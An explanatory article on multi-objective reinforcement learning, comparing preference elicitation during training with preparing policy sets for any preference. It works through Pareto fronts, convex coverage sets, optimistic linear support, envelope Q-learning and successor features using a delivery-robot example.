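# Asking for a user's preferences during training, or training a policy for any preference

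## When can a system learn what its user prefers?

Most practical decisions serve more than one goal, and the goals conflict. The operator of a reservoir wants electricity from the dam, water for the farms downstream and a low risk of flooding. A doctor wants a treatment that works and has mild side effects. Multi-objective optimisation is the study of problems like these, and multi-objective reinforcement learning is the branch for systems that learn by trial and error how to act over many steps. In either field a computer can work out which trade-offs are possible, but the right one depends on the person who has to live with the result, so that person has to supply some information at some point.

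A system can ask about its user's preferences during training, and then concentrate on finding the behaviour that user wants. Alternatively, it can prepare for every preference a user might have and leave the choice until later. The first approach takes up a person's time during training, while the second takes computation, some of it spent on behaviour that nobody will ever use.

### A robot with four policies

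The user of a delivery robot might care about speed and saving energy. Each of these is an objective, a quantity the user cares about, with its own score. A policy is a rule that determines what the robot does in each situation, such as how fast it takes a corner or when it goes around a ramp.

The usual mathematical model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function. Only the reward function differs from the ordinary, single-objective model. After each step, it gives the robot a reward vector, with one number per objective, instead of a single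 number.

The value vector of a policy is the total reward it can expect on each objective:

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward vector after the first step, r₂ the one after the second, and so on. The discount factor is γ, and E is the average over many runs. For example, a delivery might take three steps, with rewards for speed and energy saving of (3, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 3). If later steps count in full (γ = 1), the value vector is (8, 7).

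Suppose the robot has four possible policies, with the value vectors below. The last three columns show how good each policy is for three different owners.

| Policy | Speed, energy saving | Owner with weights (0.9, 0.1) | Owner with weights (0.5, 0.5) | Owner with weights (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | 9.1 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| B | (8, 7) | 7.9 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| C | (5, 8) | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
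| D | (1, 10) | 1.9 | 5.5 | 9.1 |

In the second column, speed falls and energy saving rises from each row to the next, so no policy is better than another on both objectives. All four are on the Pareto front, the set of policies for which no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A fifth policy worth (7, 6) would not be on the front, because B is better on both objectives.

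To get any further the system needs a utility function, which turns a value vector into one number saying how good it is for a given user. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

u(V) = w₁ × speed + w₂ × energy saving

The weight vector consists of two non-negative weights that sum to one and give the importance of each objective. The table's three owners differ only in their weights, and they end up with A, B and D respectively. A is best when the weight on speed is above 0.75, D when it is below 0.3, and B in between.

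No weighting makes C the best policy. It beats B only when the weight on speed is below 0.25, and at those weights D beats both. C still belongs on the Pareto front, because a user's utility need not be a weighted sum. An owner who insists on an energy score of at least 8, and then wants as much speed as possible, would choose C from these four. For owners whose utility is a weighted sum, A, B and D are enough. A set like this, which contains a best policy for every weight vector, is called a convex coverage set.

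### Before, during, after, or again and again

Operations researchers were classifying methods by when preferences are given well before reinforcement learning researchers did. *Mathematical programming with multiple objectives* (Hwang, Paidy and colleagues, 1980) sorts about two dozen methods by whether the decision maker gives preferences beforehand (a priori), progressively, afterwards (a posteriori) or not at all. Reinforcement learning researchers have kept the first three categories, though they usually call the second "interactive". When a robot is in daily service, preferences can also arrive repeatedly and change over time.

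Hayes and colleagues use a finer division, with six scenarios. Each has a learning or planning phase and a phase in which the system carries out one policy, and some have a selection phase in between. Three of the scenarios come from a 2013 survey by Roijers and colleagues, and Hayes and colleagues added the other three.

In the *known utility function* scenario, the user gives their preferences before the search. The robot's owner announces weights of (0.5, 0.5), and the system trains B. With a weighted sum, this is a single-objective problem. Hayes and colleagues still include the scenario because some other utility functions make the conversion to a single reward intractable.

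In two scenarios, preferences arrive after the search. In the *unknown utility function* scenario, someone states the utility function explicitly after training. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of goods for sale on an open market, where prices can change considerably before planning is complete. The final prices act as weights, and picking the best policy from a prepared set is then simple arithmetic. In the *decision support* scenario, nobody writes the function down. A patient with a serious illness would struggle to say in advance how much extra chance of a cure would make up for how much nausea, but can look at the available treatments and choose one. The reservoir also fits this scenario, since its many stakeholders have no agreed formula and a local council may have to choose for them.

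In the *interactive decision support* scenario, the user answers questions during the learning phase, so the system has to learn how its environment works and what its user wants at the same time. Hayes and colleagues illustrate this with a journey planner. A traveller can easily put a figure on cost or travel time, but much less easily on comfort or reliability, so at various points during learning the planner shows some candidate journeys and the traveller ranks them. Preference elicitation means finding out a utility function by asking questions. In a comparison query, the system shows the user two outcomes or policies and asks which is better. An approach is interactive if it elicits preferences while the search for policies is still going on.

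In the remaining scenarios, preferences keep changing. In the *dynamic utility function* scenario, the weights change over time, as a country's priorities for military purchasing do when its government changes. One could train a single policy and adapt it after each change, but Hayes and colleagues point out that the system would behave badly while it adapted. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed storing a finite number of policies, then choosing a suitable one whenever new weights arrive and improving it.

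In the *review and adjust* scenario, the user picks a policy from a set, reviews it before the system carries it out, and may choose a different one. The review can also change the objectives. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller that treats pollution as one objective until somebody looks at a map and notices how much of it collects around a school. Pollution near schools then becomes a separate objective. A set of policies prepared for any preference therefore covers only preferences over the objectives that somebody thought to score.

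### Why one scenario ends with a policy and another with a set

Hayes and colleagues also sort the six scenarios by what training must produce. The known-utility and interactive scenarios require a single policy, and the other four require a set of policies.

In the unknown-utility scenario, the weights could still be anything when training stops, so the system has to keep at least A, B and D. If it has discarded A and the owner's weights turn out to be (0.9, 0.1), the best remaining choice is B, with a utility of 7.9 instead of 9.1.

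In the interactive scenario, the system also starts without knowing the user's preferences, but it learns about them from the user's answers during training and may know enough to commit by the end. It doesn't need the exact weights. Any weight on speed between 0.3 and 0.75 leads to B, so the questions only have to establish that the owner's weight is in that range.

A system that asks for preferences during training delivers a single policy only if the user's answers settle which policy is best. The two scenarios can also overlap. *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Guo, 2024) describes a method that first runs a conventional search, ignoring preferences, to find a rough approximation of the Pareto front, and then starts asking the user. *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft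 University of Technology, describes an interactive method that produces a compact set of policies from the region the user favours. The robot's owner would also end up with a set of policies after stopping too soon. If the answers only narrow the weight on speed to between 0.6 and 0.9, either A or B could be the best policy, so it is sensible to deliver both. The difference between the two kinds of scenario is therefore probably better understood as how much uncertainty is left when training ends.

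### Where asking during the search came from

The interactive idea is about half a century old. In *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, Zionts and Wallenius (1976) considered a single decision maker who could not state a utility function but whose choices implicitly followed one. This function was either a weighted sum of the objectives or, more generally, a concave function of them (roughly, one in which further gains are worth less and less). In their method, the decision maker answers yes-or-no questions about whether particular trade-offs are welcome, and they proved that the method converges.

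Kaliszewski and Zionts (2004) describe the mechanism in more detail in *A generalization of the Zionts-Wallenius multiple criteria decision making algorithm*. The algorithm computes a trial solution from a set of weights, and the user compares it with neighbouring solutions. If two solutions are too alike to compare, the user instead judges whether a given gain on some criteria is worth a given loss on others. Every answer becomes an inequality that the weights must satisfy. In the robot's case, an owner who prefers B to A must have a weight on speed below 0.75. The next trial solution uses weights that satisfy all the inequalities so far, so the search narrows with each round.

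Kaliszewski and Zionts also explain why they would not elicit the full function first. They grant that doing so is formally elegant, but object that many real decision makers can't or don't want to reveal such a function. It demands a lot of them, assumes that the function exists, and leaves them with nothing to do during the selection. *Comparative Evaluation of Prior Versus Progressive Articulation of Preference in Bicriterion Optimization* (1986), by Klein, Moskowitz and Ravindran, compares the two approaches from the user's side. In a quality-control problem, the study compared an interactive method based on paired comparisons with a utility function measured beforehand, examining how easy each method was to use, which solutions people preferred, and how much insight each gave into the problem.

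The idea came late to reinforcement learning. Hayes and colleagues credit Vamplew and colleagues with first proposing, in 2011, that users state their preferences while the learner is still training. This setting is harder than that of Zionts and Wallenius, whose solver started with objectives and constraints as known functions. A reinforcement learner has to discover through experience what is achievable, and it can't show its user a good policy until it has learned one.

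An early example is Q-steering, which Vamplew and colleagues published in 2015. The user names a target, such as a speed of 6 and an energy score of 8, and the system learns to alternate between several basic policies so that its average reward comes as close to the target as possible. The user can look at a plot of what the basic policies achieve and move the target, and the system adapts at once. Zeng calls the literature on interactive multi-objective reinforcement learning "still very limited".

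### The case for each side

The argument for asking early is mainly that it avoids waste. If the robot's owner puts a weight of 0.9 on speed, every hour of training on C and D goes into policies that this owner will never run. Li and Guo argue that the same holds at scale, since many of the policies on a full Pareto front won't suit the user. Searching for them uses up computation, and presenting them adds to the user's work and brings irrelevant options into the decision. With limited computation, a full search may also cover the front so unevenly that it misses the policy the user would have liked best. Hayes and colleagues add that an interactive system settles on the user's preferences sooner, which matters when the system is learning while in use. They also think the user decides better after seeing some of what the system has learned about the achievable trade-offs.

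The argument for preparing a set of policies starts from how badly people guess weights. Hayes and colleagues describe the common practice, in which an engineer picks a reward function, trains the system, looks at its behaviour, and adjusts the rewards until the result seems acceptable. This can be misleading. In the robot example, an engineer who wants a slightly faster robot and raises the weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.7 gets no change, because B is still the best policy. At 0.8 the robot switches to A, and its energy score drops from 7 to 1. Hayes and colleagues also describe a real case, the control of a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues got acceptable results in 2012 with a single reward. A year later Brys and colleagues tried several utility functions on the same task, and some of the resulting policies were better than the originals.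 With a full set of policies, the people responsible can see the trade-offs before they choose, and the engineer doesn't have to guess for them. If they change their minds later, the system switches to another policy without retraining.

Much of this second argument, though, counts against fixing the weights in advance, which an interactive system doesn't do either. Its user also sees behaviour before committing to anything. The 2026 conference version of Li and Guo's paper uses this point to support asking during training, arguing that people often don't know exactly what they want until they see different behaviours.

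An interactive user, however, sees only the policies that the search has produced so far. Suppose that the robot's owner sees A and D first and prefers A. This answer shows only that the weight on speed is above 0.5, so the owner might still prefer B, but a method that narrowed the search too quickly could head for A and never find B. Zeng's method, for example, restricts each new round of search to policies that improve on the user's last choice. In tests with a simulated user, it converged faster than non-interactive methods when the preferences leaned strongly towards one objective, but it also risked getting trapped in local optima, which are policies that look best only in comparison with their near neighbours.

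The prepared set still has a clear advantage in avoiding retraining. If an interactive system has delivered only B and its owner decides six months later that speed matters most, A has to be trained from whatever the first search left behind.

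## How many policies are needed to be ready for any preference?

A prepared set of policies avoids retraining only if it contains a suitable policy for whatever preference the owner has. For the delivery robot, three policies were enough for every owner whose utility is a weighted sum, but the set also needed a fourth, C, for an owner who insisted on an energy score of at least 8. The number of policies needed therefore depends on what the designers can assume about the utility function. It also depends on whether the robot may pick its policy at random.

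### The Pareto front and the convex coverage set

Let Vᵢ(π) be the value of policy π on objective i. Policy π dominates policy π′ when

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for at least one i

The Pareto front is the set of undominated policies:

PF(Π) = {π ∈ Π : no π′ ∈ Π dominates π}

Here Π is the set of all policies the system may use. The Pareto front suits a designer who knows only that the utility function is increasing, meaning that more of one objective and no less of the others always makes the user better off. A dominated policy can't be the best for such a user. The designer can't safely drop any policy on the front, because each is the best choice under some increasing utility function.

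A convex coverage set relies on a stronger assumption, that utility is a weighted sum. A set S of policies qualifies if each member is best for at least one weight vector, and if

for every w there is a π ∈ S such that w·V(π) ≥ w·V(π′) for all π′ ∈ Π

where w·V is the weighted sum of the values in V. In the robot example, let w be the weight on speed. Then B is worth 7 + w, C is worth 8 − 3w and D is worth 10 − 9w. C comes closest to being the best policy at w = 0.3, where it is worth 7.1, while B and D are both worth 7.3.

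C beats B at the lowest weights on speed and beats D at weights above a third, but at every weight either B or D beats C. Ruling out C therefore requires comparing it with both. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015), in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination*, point out that this makes a convex coverage set harder to check than a Pareto front, for which it is enough to compare policies two at a time. Their algorithm solves a small optimisation problem for each candidate policy to find out whether any weight vector makes that policy the best.

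### Which assumptions lead to which set

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, worked out which set is needed under which assumptions, and Hayes and colleagues later placed their six scenarios in the same scheme. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy may choose at random. When the system needs a set of policies, there are four cases:

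| | Deterministic policies only | Stochastic policies allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Utility is a weighted sum** | Convex coverage set | Convex coverage set |
| **Utility is merely increasing** | Pareto front, with one policy for each value vector | Convex coverage set, whose policies the system mixes |

The first row is simple because a weighted sum can be taken step by step:

w·(r₁ + γr₂ + …) = w·r₁ + γ(w·r₂) + …

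Each weight vector therefore turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward. Such a problem always has a best policy that is deterministic and stationary, which means that it takes the same action every time it reaches a given state.

With other utility functions, the best action in the same state can depend on what has happened before. Suppose that a user's utility is the smaller of the two totals, and that the last action earns either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If the system has already collected (3, 3), the first option is better, since it leads to (7, 7) instead of (3, 8). If it has collected (5, 0), the second is better, since (5, 5) has a higher minimum than (9, 4).

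A deterministic policy may also need to change its behaviour over time. The survey adapts an example from D. J. White (1982), with one state and three actions that give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action gives a value vector of (10, 10). Alternating between the first two gives about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both objectives. A search restricted to stationary policies would keep the third action on its Pareto front and never find the alternating policy. So the lower left cell of the table requires searching a much larger class of policies, and the final set of policies is also larger.

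If the system may choose at random, three policies are enough for the robot again. Suppose it runs B on two thirds of its deliveries and D on one third, and picks at random before each one. Its average value vector is

⅔ × (8, 7) + ⅓ × (1, 10) = (5.67, 8)

C is worth (5, 8), so the mixture is just as good on energy and better on speed. Other proportions give every point on the straight line between B and D, and mixtures of A and B give the line between A and B. No policy can lie above these lines, since it would be the best for some weight vector and so already in the convex coverage set. The mixed policies have to be neighbours, however. A mixture of A and D that averages 8 on energy averages only 3 on speed, which is worse than C.

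A, B and D are therefore enough to build the whole Pareto front, which now has infinitely many points. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a system needs to compute a Pareto front only in the lower left case, although most of the literature treats the front as the standard solution to multi-objective problems.

The mixture beats C only on average, though. If an owner wants every delivery to score at least 8 on energy, two out of three would fall short on average, because B scores 7. Hayes and colleagues distinguish between users who care about the average over many runs and users who care about each run separately, such as a patient who will have a treatment only once. They considered it an open question what a coverage set should be for the second kind of user. Sometimes randomness is unacceptable in itself. The survey's example is a doctor who tosses a coin to choose a treatment, and Hayes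 and colleagues mention a dam controller that might empty the reservoir.

Trying more weights doesn't help when mixing is ruled out and utility may not be a weighted sum. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) describes a test on vehicle paths whose Pareto front has dents, like the one where C sits. A planner that kept all undominated paths in one search tree found 124 Pareto-optimal solutions in 30 seconds. A weighted-sum planner, run for 30 seconds on each of 101 weightings, covered less of the front in total. The extra paths would matter only to users whose utility isn't a weighted sum.

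### Finding the set without trying every weight

There are infinitely many weight vectors, so a system can't simply train a policy for each. Roijers and colleagues proposed a method called optimistic linear support, which picks a finite number of weight vectors and hands each to an ordinary single-objective solver. It builds on an algorithm that Hsien-Te Cheng published in 1988 for a different kind of planning problem. The method works as follows:

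1. Solve the problem with all the weight on one objective, once for each objective, and store the policies found.
2. Find the corner weights, where the best stored policy changes from one to another.
3. For each corner weight, calculate how much better than the stored policies an undiscovered policy could possibly be.
4. Solve the problem at the corner weight with the largest possible improvement. If this gives a new policy, store it and work out the new corners.
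5. Stop when no corner weight is left to check.

Checking the corners is enough because each policy's utility is a straight line when plotted against the weight. Between two adjacent corners, the best stored utility is also a straight line, so a new policy's advantage over it changes at a constant rate and is greatest at one of those corners. If no policy improves on the stored ones at any corner, then no policy improves on them at any other weight.

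For the robot, the method needs five solves:

| Solve | Weight on speed | Largest possible improvement | Result | New corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | unknown | D | none yet |
| 2 | 1 | unknown | A | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | B | 0.3 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | nothing new | none |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | nothing new | none |

After the first two solves, the method has A and D, which both have a utility of 5.5 at a weight of 0.5. The best achievable utility is 10 at both extremes, and between two solved points its graph against the weight can't rise above the straight line joining them. At 0.5 it is therefore at most 10, so a new policy could improve on A and D by at most 4.5. The third solve, at 0.5, finds B, with a utility of 7.5. B ties with D at 0.3 and with A at 0.75, so the method solves at these two corners next. Neither solve produces a new policy, so the search ends.

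The last two solves only confirm that the set is complete. A designer could stop after the third, knowing that no owner can lose more than 1.2. Roijers and colleagues report that accepting even a small error can cut the running time by orders of magnitude. The search is also shorter if the designer knows something about the weights. If the owner's weight on speed is known to be between 0.4 and 0.7, the search can start from those two values, find B both times and stop.

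With two objectives, each solve after the first two either finds a new policy or confirms that none is missing between two neighbours. Finding k policies (k ≥ 2) therefore normally takes 2k − 1 solves. In *Efficient Methods for Multi-Objective Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Roijers (2015) says the number of solves also grows linearly with the number of policies for three objectives, but that methods which handle all objectives inside the solver are typically faster when there are many objectives.

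The set is guaranteed to be complete only if the solver is exact. If the solver's error stays below a known bound, the set's error has a matching bound. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) applies the method to reinforcement learning, where each solve is a training run. Training runs often have no useful error bound, and a poor run at a corner weight can be mistaken for proof that there are no more policies to find.

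### Growth with the number of objectives

The simplest alternative is to spread weight vectors evenly and solve the problem at each one. If every weight is a multiple of 0.1 and there are d objectives, the number of weight vectors is

(10 + d − 1)! / (10! × (d − 1)!)

This gives 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 3,003 for six. With ten objectives there are 92,378.

On the robot, the grid takes 11 solves to find A, B and D, while optimistic linear support takes 5. The grid's results also don't show whether the set is complete. Suppose there were a fifth policy worth (9, 4.3), which would be best for weights on speed between about 0.73 and 0.77. The grid would miss it because it tries no weights in that range, but optimistic linear support would find it at the corner weight of 0.75. Missing it here would hardly matter, since no owner would lose more than 0.075.

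However, the grid count measures the work of a crude search, and fewer policies may be needed because many weight vectors can share a best policy, as 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 do in the robot's case. If there are finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and some subset of these is always a convex coverage set. This upper limit is of little practical use, since two actions in each of 20 states already give more than a million such policies.

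Pareto fronts can be very large even with two objectives. Benabbou and Lust (2019), in *An Interactive Polyhedral Approach for Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization with Incomplete Preference Information*, note that the number of Pareto-optimal solutions can be exponential in the size of the problem, as it is for spanning trees. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects every point of a network without forming a loop. Suppose eleven towns lie in a row, and each pair of neighbours can be connected by either of two cables, one that requires only money and one that requires only time. Either cable requires 1 unit for the first pair, 2 for the second, 4 for the third and so on up to 512. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to connect the towns, and for all of them money and time add up to 1,023. Using less of one always requires an equal amount more of the other, so all 1,024 are on the Pareto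 front.

For a user whose utility is a weighted sum, two of these networks are enough, the one that costs no money and the one that takes no time. Designers who can't assume a weighted sum may still be able to use an approximate front. Under one definition in the survey by Roijers and colleagues, a solution can be dropped if another is worse by no more than a small slack on each objective. With a slack of 100 units, six networks can represent all 1,024.

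Roijers and colleagues compared the two kinds of set on randomly generated team decisions, in which each pay-off depends on the choices of only a few team members. With five objectives and 10 members, the Pareto set had 230 solutions on average and the convex coverage set had 65. With 30 members, the averages were 51,745 and 1,575. With 10 members, the convex coverage set took longer to compute because of the extra checking, at 238 milliseconds compared with 33 for the Pareto set. With 28 members it was faster, at 228 seconds compared with 1,650. The pay-offs were random, so these ratios may not carry over to other problems, but the convex coverage set also grew more slowly than the Pareto set in a more realistic test about a mining company.

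Even so, 1,575 is a lot of policies, and a convex coverage set can itself grow exponentially. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, constructs problems with a series of stages, each of which either adds one unit to its own objective or adds nothing. With d stages there are 2ᵈ possible totals, and each is the only best one for some weight vector. This construction allows negative weights. Without them, taking every unit is always best and one policy is enough. But if each stage instead offers a choice between a unit of one objective and a unit of another, and no two stages share an objective, then ten stages with 20 objectives require 1,024 policies even with non-negative weights. Yang also cites results on shortest paths in which the number of necessary solutions grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network, even when the number of objectives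 is fixed. Benabbou and Lust also warn that the solutions optimal for some weights may be very numerous, so they ask the decision maker questions to narrow them down.

Such sets have some structure that makes them easier to explore. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that the achievable value vectors form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, and that deterministic policies reach all its corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers a related polytope, which describes how often each policy visits each state and what it does there, and shows that policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state. With two actions in each of 20 states, a search that moves from corner to corner has at most 20 changes to try at each step, instead of about a million policies, though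 it may still have to visit a great many corners.

The system can also avoid storing complete policies. Yang considers a planner that reserves a few first actions in advance and works out the rest once the weights are known. In one example, a logistics terminal has four departure bays, and covering every weight vector takes four routes. Reserving two bays is enough, because each leads to two of the routes. This works only if there is time to plan after the weights are known. Finding the smallest set of first actions that suffices is also NP-complete, even with two objectives, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Another way to avoid a long list of policies is to train a single network that takes the weights as an input, as in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026).

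## How is one policy trained to serve any preference?

A preference-conditioned policy is a network that takes the weight vector as an input, alongside the sensor readings, so the same network can make the delivery robot drive fast when the weights are (0.9, 0.1) and gently when they are (0.1, 0.9). De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that similar preferences often require similar behaviour, so a system that trains a separate policy for each has to learn the same things repeatedly. For example, the robot has to steer round corners and find the door whatever the owner's weights are.

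### How the weights enter the training

During training there is no user to state a preference, so the system makes preferences up. It typically draws a random weight vector at the start of each practice run and keeps it until the run ends. In the method that de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested, a second network, the critic, predicts the value vector from each state. After an action, the system compares the outcome with this prediction, one objective at a time. The differences form an advantage vector A, which shows how much better or worse than expected the action turned out. Training then adjusts the policy π to increase

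E[Σ log π(a | s, w) × (w·A)]

Training makes an action more likely when w·A is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose that taking a corner at full speed turns out 2 better than expected on speed and 1 worse on energy. With weights of 0.9 on speed and 0.1 on energy, w·A is 1.7, so the robot will do this more often. If the weights are swapped, w·A is −0.7, and the robot will do it less.

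The weights determine which actions count as good in the loss, the quantity that training minimises (here the negative of the expression above). They are also an input to the network, which lets it act differently for different owners. If the weights appeared only in the loss, the network would learn one compromise for everybody.

Experience gathered under one weight vector can be useful for others, because the reward vector doesn't depend on the weights. A step with reward vector (3, 2) is worth 2.9 to an owner with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and 2.1 to one with (0.1, 0.9). A method that learns from stored steps can therefore train on each step many times, with different weights.

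### Envelope Q-learning

An influential method of this kind is envelope Q-learning, which Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) introduced in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*. Ordinary Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that follows if the system takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate towards a target, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state s′.

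In the multi-objective version, Q(s, a, w) is a vector with one estimate per objective. An earlier method by Abels and colleagues looks for the best next action using only the estimates for the current weights w. Envelope Q-learning also searches the estimates for other weight vectors w′:

y = r + γQ(s′, a\*, w\*), where a\* and w\* are the a′ and w′ that maximise w·Q(s′, a′, w′)

Here y is the target. The current weights w still determine which estimate is best, but that estimate may come from training under different weights.

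Suppose the robot has discovered B, worth (8, 7), while practising with a weight of 0.7 on speed. At a weight of 0.5, its estimates still lead to D, worth (1, 10). The older update for 0.5 would keep building on D, with a utility of 5.5, until the robot found B again under those weights. The envelope update finds B among the estimates for 0.7, calculates its utility at 0.5 as 7.5, and uses it straight away.

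Yang and colleagues proved that this procedure converges when the updates are exact. They measured the distance between two sets of estimates by the largest difference in utility over all states, actions and weights:

d(Q, Q′) = max |w·(Q(s, a, w) − Q′(s, a, w))|

Each full round of updates multiplies this distance by at most γ. The update leaves the optimal values unchanged, so the estimates approach them in utility. With γ = 0.9, the largest error falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. The proof doesn't require the vectors themselves to agree. For example, at a weight of 0.75 on speed, A and B are both worth 7.75, so either vector is correct.

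A neural network can't update its estimates exactly for every state, action and preference weight. If each round adds an error of at most ε, the final error is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. The proof doesn't guarantee that ε is small.

In practice, the method searches a random batch of weight vectors instead of all of them. It combines two losses, the squared distance between the predicted and target vectors and the difference between their utilities. Training starts with the first loss and gradually shifts to the second. The best vector can jump as the weights change, as it does from B to A at 0.75, and a network has difficulty fitting many such jumps. The best vector's utility doesn't jump, but training on utility alone wouldn't tie the predictions to outcomes the robot can achieve.

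Yang and colleagues tested the envelope method on a tree of forking paths with a fruit at the end of each. The fruits differ in six nutrients, and each fruit is the best choice for some weighting of them. With 64 fruits, the envelope method scored 0.987 out of 1 on a measure of how completely and accurately it had found the convex coverage set, compared with 0.914 for the older update. With 128 fruits, both did worse. On a simpler benchmark with ten treasures, the two scored almost the same (0.994 and 0.989). In a version of Super Mario with five objectives, the envelope method achieved about twice the average utility (321 compared with 163), although results varied widely between runs.

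### Inferring weights after training

A user who can state weights enters them directly. Yang and colleagues also considered tasks with hidden weights, in which the system receives only a single reward, without its breakdown by objective. The network stays fixed while the system searches for the weights. It draws weight vectors from a bell-shaped distribution, runs the policy with each one, and shifts the centre of the distribution towards those that earn more reward.

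In the fruit tree, 15 runs were enough for good results. When only protein counted, the system inferred a weight of 0.96 for protein, and when only vitamins counted, it inferred 0.75 for vitamins. Super Mario was harder, even with 100 runs. In three of five variants of the game, each with only one objective that mattered, the system inferred the largest weight for that objective. In one of the other two, only defeating enemies counted, but the system gave coins a weight of 0.39 and enemies 0.23.

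This method elicits preferences after training, using numerical scores instead of comparison queries. The scores can't distinguish between weights that lead to the same policy, such as the speed weights between 0.3 and 0.75, which all lead to B. The inferred weights would therefore be a poor guide to what the owner would want if the available policies changed.

### Re-scoring and combining old policies

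Another line of work keeps several policies and makes better use of them when the weights change. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) set out the approach in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of some measurable features φ. The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals of those features that it can expect:

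ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

The value of the policy under any weights is then ψ(s, a)·w. If the features are the rewards for the separate objectives, ψ is a value vector for each state and action. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* uses this equivalence to show that researchers in the two fields had been working on the same problem.

The successor features depend on the environment and the policy, and the weights enter only in the final multiplication. No new experience is therefore needed to calculate that, for a new owner with weights of (0.6, 0.4), A is worth 6.4, B 7.6 and D 4.6. Barreto and colleagues note that re-evaluating old policies would otherwise be hard to justify, since the same computation could go into training new ones.

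The system can also combine stored policies, through what they call generalised policy improvement. In each state, it considers every possible action followed by every stored policy, and takes the action with the best result:

π(s) = the action a that maximises the largest of ψ₁(s, a)·w, ψ₂(s, a)·w, …

Suppose that a different delivery consists of a corridor and then a ramp, with these rewards for speed and energy saving:

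| | Drive fast | Drive gently |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | (4, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Ramp | (4, 0) | (2, 5) |

One stored policy always drives fast and earns (8, 1), and the other always drives gently and earns (3, 7). With equal weights and no discounting, they are worth 4.5 and 5. In the corridor, driving fast and then following the gentle policy would earn (6, 6), which is worth 6. Driving gently first would be worth at most 5. The robot therefore drives fast in the corridor and, by the same calculation, gently on the ramp. This combination is better than either stored policy and needs no further training.

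Barreto and colleagues proved that, from every state, the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy. If the value estimates are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). With an error of 0.1, the combined policy could therefore earn up to 2 units less reward than the best stored policy when γ = 0.9, and up to 20 less when γ = 0.99. The guarantee may therefore be of little use for long tasks with approximate values.

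The theorem also doesn't show how close the combination is to the best possible policy. If every stored policy is poor for the new weights, the combination may be poor too. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* proves that the combined policy is optimal for any weights if the stored policies form a convex coverage set. But running the best stored policy alone would then also be optimal from the start of the task, so combining policies is most useful when the set is incomplete.

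*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that the guarantee holds for any estimates of the policies' values, not only those from successor features. A preference-conditioned network can supply these estimates, because it behaves as a different policy for each weight vector it receives. The system can then try several weight vectors in the network and judge the results by the owner's actual weights. Envelope Q-learning performs the same search during training.

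Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) adapted a 2023 method of this kind to truck driving in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*. The truck's three objectives, all measured in money, are the driver's pay, the cost of energy, and the revenue for arriving minus the cost of any collision. The method picks corner weights for training, as optimistic linear support does, rather than drawing weights at random. Its learning algorithm doesn't estimate the value of each action, so it combines the policies' action probabilities instead, which the original theorem doesn't directly cover. In a highway simulator, the truck's driving changed with the weights at several traffic densities.

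### Serving any reward function

All these methods require someone to choose the objectives before training. In a small enough world, successor features can avoid this. The designer gives every possible step (a state, an action and the next state) its own feature, which is 1 when that step occurs and 0 otherwise. The successor features record how often a policy will make each step, with later steps counting for less. Any reward function is a list of weights, one for each step. With 20 states and two actions, this takes 20 × 2 × 20 = 800 features. A robot with a camera has far too many possible states to give each step its own feature.

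Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier proposed in 2021, compress the list. One network, B, turns each state into a short vector. Another, F, takes a state, an action and a vector z that identifies a policy. The system trains them so that F(s, a, z)·B(s′) approximates how often that policy will later visit s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. When a user supplies a reward function r, the system computes

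z = average of r(s′)B(s′) over stored states

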